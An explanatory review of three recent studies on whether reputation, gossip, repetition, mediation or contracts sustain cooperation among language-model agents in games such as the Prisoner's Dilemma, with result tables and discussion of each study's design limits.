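Experimenters can ask language models to keep track of one another's reputations without first teaching them what a reputation is. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), using a system called RepuNet. Each group had 20 agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The instructions, printed in a longer version of the paper (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025), described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic or public-spirited.

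After an encounter, an agent writes a short opinion of its partner and of itself, and expresses each as a number from −1 to 1. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact and whether to gossip about the partner to another agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is, partly from the speaker's reputation, and may then drop a contact. To update an opinion, the model reads the old one and an account of the latest encounter, then writes a new one, so no formula sets how much weight the latest encounter gets.

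The agents faced three situations.

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.
- **Saving energy.** Each agent decides whether to join a voluntary programme that benefits everybody but is inconvenient for those who take part. It can change its mind every five rounds.
- **Investment.** A trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor agrees, the money doubles, and the trustee can then keep to the agreement or break it.

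The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds of five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

In Ren and colleagues' figures, cooperation fell below 20% only when they removed the whole system, although they write that it also did so when they removed just reputation. With gossip alone, cooperation was somewhat higher, though the results varied widely between runs.

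The system seems to have changed how self-interested agents behaved. If all ten public-spirited agents joined the energy programme, a participation rate of 85% means seven of the ten self-interested ones joined too. Cutting off defectors couldn't have produced this result, because an agent without contacts still has to decide whether to take part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, some of the rise in cooperation could come from isolated defectors playing fewer games.

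Without gossip, when agents formed opinions only from their own encounters, cooperation was still between 81% and 96%. Gossip added two to four percentage points, about as much as the runs typically differed from one another. This weakens the evidence for shared reputation, because most of the effect came from agents remembering their own partners, choosing whom to keep and reflecting on their own conduct.

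The reflection prompts ask agents to assess their own trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence. A language model that has just assessed how helpful it is may act more helpfully even if nobody else will ever know. Removing reputation also removed these prompts, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the threat of losing partners. Ren and colleagues also didn't test a version in which agents formed reputations but couldn't choose their partners.

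Agents combine the same three criteria into one score for each other, so an honest but incompetent partner could get the same score as a capable but selfish one. This made little difference in games where every agent could perform both actions, but it would make the score hard to interpret for real work.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with how people gossip. But 85% of agents were taking part by the end, so the gossip may have been mostly positive because it was accurate. Ren and colleagues repeated only the Prisoner's Dilemma on other models. Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 95% cooperation with the system, compared with 10% and 25% respectively without it.

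### Gossip about strangers

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests indirect reciprocity more cleanly. In its main game, the donation game, no two agents meet more than once, so an agent can't reward or punish a partner later. The instructions tell all agents to pursue their own long-term interest. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does, but the recipient then sends a public message about it, which later donors can read. The message takes one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

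Donors and recipients swap roles after each round, so a donor that refuses to help in one round needs help from somebody else in the next. Refusing saves c now but may lose b one round later, so helping is worthwhile if δb is at least c. For b = 5 and c = 1, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can then be an equilibrium, provided that recipients report truthfully and donors act on the reports. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if everybody knows which round is last. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

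Without gossip, agents should always refuse to help. Two chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, refused every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. Some models therefore help strangers by default, and a study that used only such a model could mistake this for an effect of reputation.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in games of this kind, in a dilemma with changing conditions, and in a simulated market. They report that gossip consistently increased cooperation and total earnings, and that groups gradually stopped helping agents that always defected. A simple good-or-bad signal could not fully replace gossip. This fits the theory of assessment rules, because a message can include the reason for a refusal.

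They also report that agents coped with false gossip by comparing it with their own experience. In the donation game, a donor can detect a recipient's lie about it, but an agent that hears a lie about two strangers has no experience to check it against. The design does avoid the problem of missing ratings, because each recipient sends a message about the donor, who cannot retaliate since the two never meet again.

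### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

A group may have better options than a reputation system. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several options using models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four games. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of actions with neutral codes.

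- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2.
- **Public goods.** Three players decide whether to pay 1 into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Each of two players names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise the player who named the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player therefore wants to go just below the other.
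- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust money to a trustee, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

In the reputation condition, players met a random partner each round. In the simple version, they saw the partner's moves and payoffs over the last three rounds. In the fuller version, they also saw what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, and so on. In the repetition condition, the same players stayed together.

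The other two mechanisms change the game. Under mediation, a player can let a trusted program choose its move. The program might cooperate if every player delegates to it and defect otherwise. Under contracts, players agree on payments in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract could make each defector pay the other player 2, so that a cooperator always gets 2 and a defector always gets 1. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

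In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation. In the reputation condition, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Defecting against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1. If the next three partners respond by defecting, the player loses 1 each time, for an expected loss of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. This exceeds the gain and is enough to deter defection, provided the partners would otherwise have cooperated.

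The table shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved. Zero means they earned no more than if everyone had defected.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, simple history | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
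| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Reputation helped, but much less than the alternatives, and it brought no gain in the traveler's dilemma. Its best result, 67% in the trust game, reflects how often investors invested, not how often trustees shared. This is because the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever the investor invests, whether or not the trustee shares. Investors who understood the game would invest only if they expected trustees to share more than half the time, so the result suggests some confidence in trustees.

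Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels also found an advantage of repetition over reputation in their laboratory markets. Tewolde and colleagues cite an older experiment that suggests the opposite, but it tested a different question, whether people who had received help passed it on to somebody else.

Mediation and contracts did best partly because the experiment assumed they would work as promised. A mediator always followed its published plan, and every player who owed a payment made it. Many groups lack a trusted mediator or a way to enforce payments, and these are the groups most likely to rely on reputation.

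The models also played a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates, so the only risk is that the partner won't. Reputation with simple histories did best, earning the models 4.96 out of a possible 5, compared with 4.79 under repetition, 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 without any mechanism. A record can be very useful for showing that a partner is likely to cooperate, even when it does little to discourage cheating.

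### Why good records earned so little

Under the reputation mechanisms, models defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Yet they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Since no model had a history in the first round, part of this difference may reflect a general decline in cooperation as the game went on. Still, a good record can't encourage cooperation unless others respond to it by cooperating.

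In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except Gemini 3 Flash free-rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100% of first rounds. Their first partners then had little reason to cooperate, and the next partners saw a bad record on both sides. When agents change partners, one defector can also damage the records of several agents that would otherwise have cooperated.

Even with reputation, contributing may not have raised a model's earnings in the public goods game. The two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, which were less inclined to free-ride in the first round, earned 1.007 and 1.010 per round with simple histories, compared with the 1 that every player would have earned if nobody had contributed. The four other models earned between 1.05 and 1.22. If users had switched to whichever model earned most, the two that started more cooperatively would probably have lost users.

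Tewolde and colleagues did study such switching for other mechanisms, using replicator dynamics. With repetition, the gain from cooperation rose from 59% to 99% of the maximum, and with mediation and contracts it rose to almost 100%. Without any mechanism, the gain fell from 7% to 2%.

They made no such calculation for reputation. When the same models play each other repeatedly, experimenters can measure what each earns against every other and work out how earnings change as the population shifts. But when cooperation depends on reputation, two models' earnings from an encounter depend on whom each met before, so a change in the population alters the result of every pairing. The rise in cooperation under the other mechanisms is therefore not evidence that selection by payoff would also strengthen cooperation based on reputation. The public goods results suggest that such selection might weaken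 it.

### Models that do not respond to the stakes as expected

Agents that cooperate to protect their reputations should cooperate more when the game is likely to continue. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 70%, 80% or 90% chance of another round, and cooperation did not rise consistently with that chance. The cooperation rates implied by the payoffs were 54%, 41% and 32% respectively with simple histories, and 47%, 36% and 41% with fuller ones.

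The models often justified their cooperation as self-interest, and many mentioned how their actions might influence others. These explanations don't establish that the value of a future reputation determined their choices. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* recommends changing the stakes for this reason. Here, the models' choices didn't change with the stakes, even though their explanations mentioned the stakes.

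It is also unclear whether reasoning makes models respond better to reputation. Zhu and colleagues dispute the conclusion of *Corrupted by Reasoning* that stronger reasoning reduces cooperation. They argue that reasoning models help when a good reputation would benefit them and refuse when helping would bring no reward, whereas chat models often help in both cases. If so, a test with no future rewards would make reasoning models look uncooperative when they were only responding to incentives.

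Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models nearly always defected in single games, whether they reasoned or not. Averaged over the four games, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned 28% of the possible gain with reputations based on simple histories and 15% with fuller ones, compared with 20% and 9% without reasoning. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the version without reasoning earned more in six of the ten combinations of history, memory length and continuation chance. Because a model can also earn more by exploiting a generous partner, these results don't establish which version cooperated more.

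### Why the results differ

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation reached 93% with RepuNet but only about 41% with simple histories in CoopEval. The payoffs can't explain much of this difference, because in both versions a player gains as much from cheating a cooperator as each player gains when both cooperate instead of defecting. The experiments also differed in other ways.

| | RepuNet | Gossip study, donation game | CoopEval, reputation condition |
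|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent knows about a partner | Its own opinion, plus gossip | Public messages about past acts | A list of recent moves and payoffs |
| Choice of partners | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions | Half self-interested, half altruistic | All self-interested | All told to maximise their own points |
| How old conduct counts | The model decides | Messages accumulate | Not at all after three rounds |

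The most important difference between the two studies is probably whether agents met the same partner again. RepuNet did nearly as well without gossip, when agents relied on their own experience. Repeated play in CoopEval also let models rely on experience, and it produced 77% cooperation in the same kind of game. Both studies found high cooperation among agents that could remember how a partner had treated them, so they agree more closely than they appear to from their headline results.

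Partner choice lets agents avoid a defector without defecting themselves, as when a RepuNet agent drops a contact. In CoopEval, an agent paired with a known defector must either cooperate and lose a point, or defect and have that defection added to its own record. With simple histories, the next partner can't tell whether the defection was justified, which is the same flaw that undermines image scoring.

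The models did slightly worse on average with fuller histories, even though these should solve this problem. The models had to work out who deserved what from a branching list of old games. The evidence that extra information does harm is weak, because about two thirds of the average gap came from the trust game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the models did better with fuller histories than with simple ones in two of the five settings Tewolde and colleagues tried. An opinion that includes the reason an agent defected may be easier to use than a complete list, which could help explain why gossip succeeded in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

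The instructions matter too. Half of RepuNet's agents began with a stated inclination to cooperate, so the others had somebody worth keeping as a contact. In the gossip study, agents reflected on their strategy before acting, and the prompt could describe the equilibrium. CoopEval gave models the rules and told them that future partners would see their moves, but it didn't ask them to judge anybody. Its groups also combined models with different tendencies, whereas each RepuNet group ran on a single model.

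Older models may also cooperate more readily. In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the single games, while the newer models almost never did. RepuNet's main results come from GPT-4o mini, which helped strangers in the gossip study even when it had nothing to gain. But a habit of cooperating can't fully explain RepuNet's results, because only 9% of choices were cooperative without the reputation system, and newer models from two other developers gave similar results with it.

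### What these experiments leave out

None of the three studies asked agents to produce work that someone then had to validate, such as a translation or a piece of research. In CoopEval, software recorded each move correctly. In the other two, agents judged whether their partners had cooperated in a game, and the players could easily tell what had happened. The task-routing experiments described earlier did involve graded work, but no agent in them could gain by exploiting another, and Johnson's simulation of a reviewing system used programmed agents instead of language models.

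The studies also didn't test a fixed penalty for a bad outcome. A RepuNet agent could lower its opinion of a cheat by any amount, and a harsh message in the gossip study had no set effect on anyone's standing. The results therefore can't show whether a score that falls faster than it rises would deter more cheating or merely exclude agents that had made one mistake.

Only CoopEval varied how long past conduct remained visible, and it hid older rounds entirely instead of gradually giving them less weight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple histories, cooperation was 49% when players saw two rounds, 41% with three and 42% with four. With fuller histories, the rates were 54%, 36% and 41%. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly. Models given a single score that weighted older conduct less wouldn't have to read those histories, so these results don't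 show how well such a score would work.
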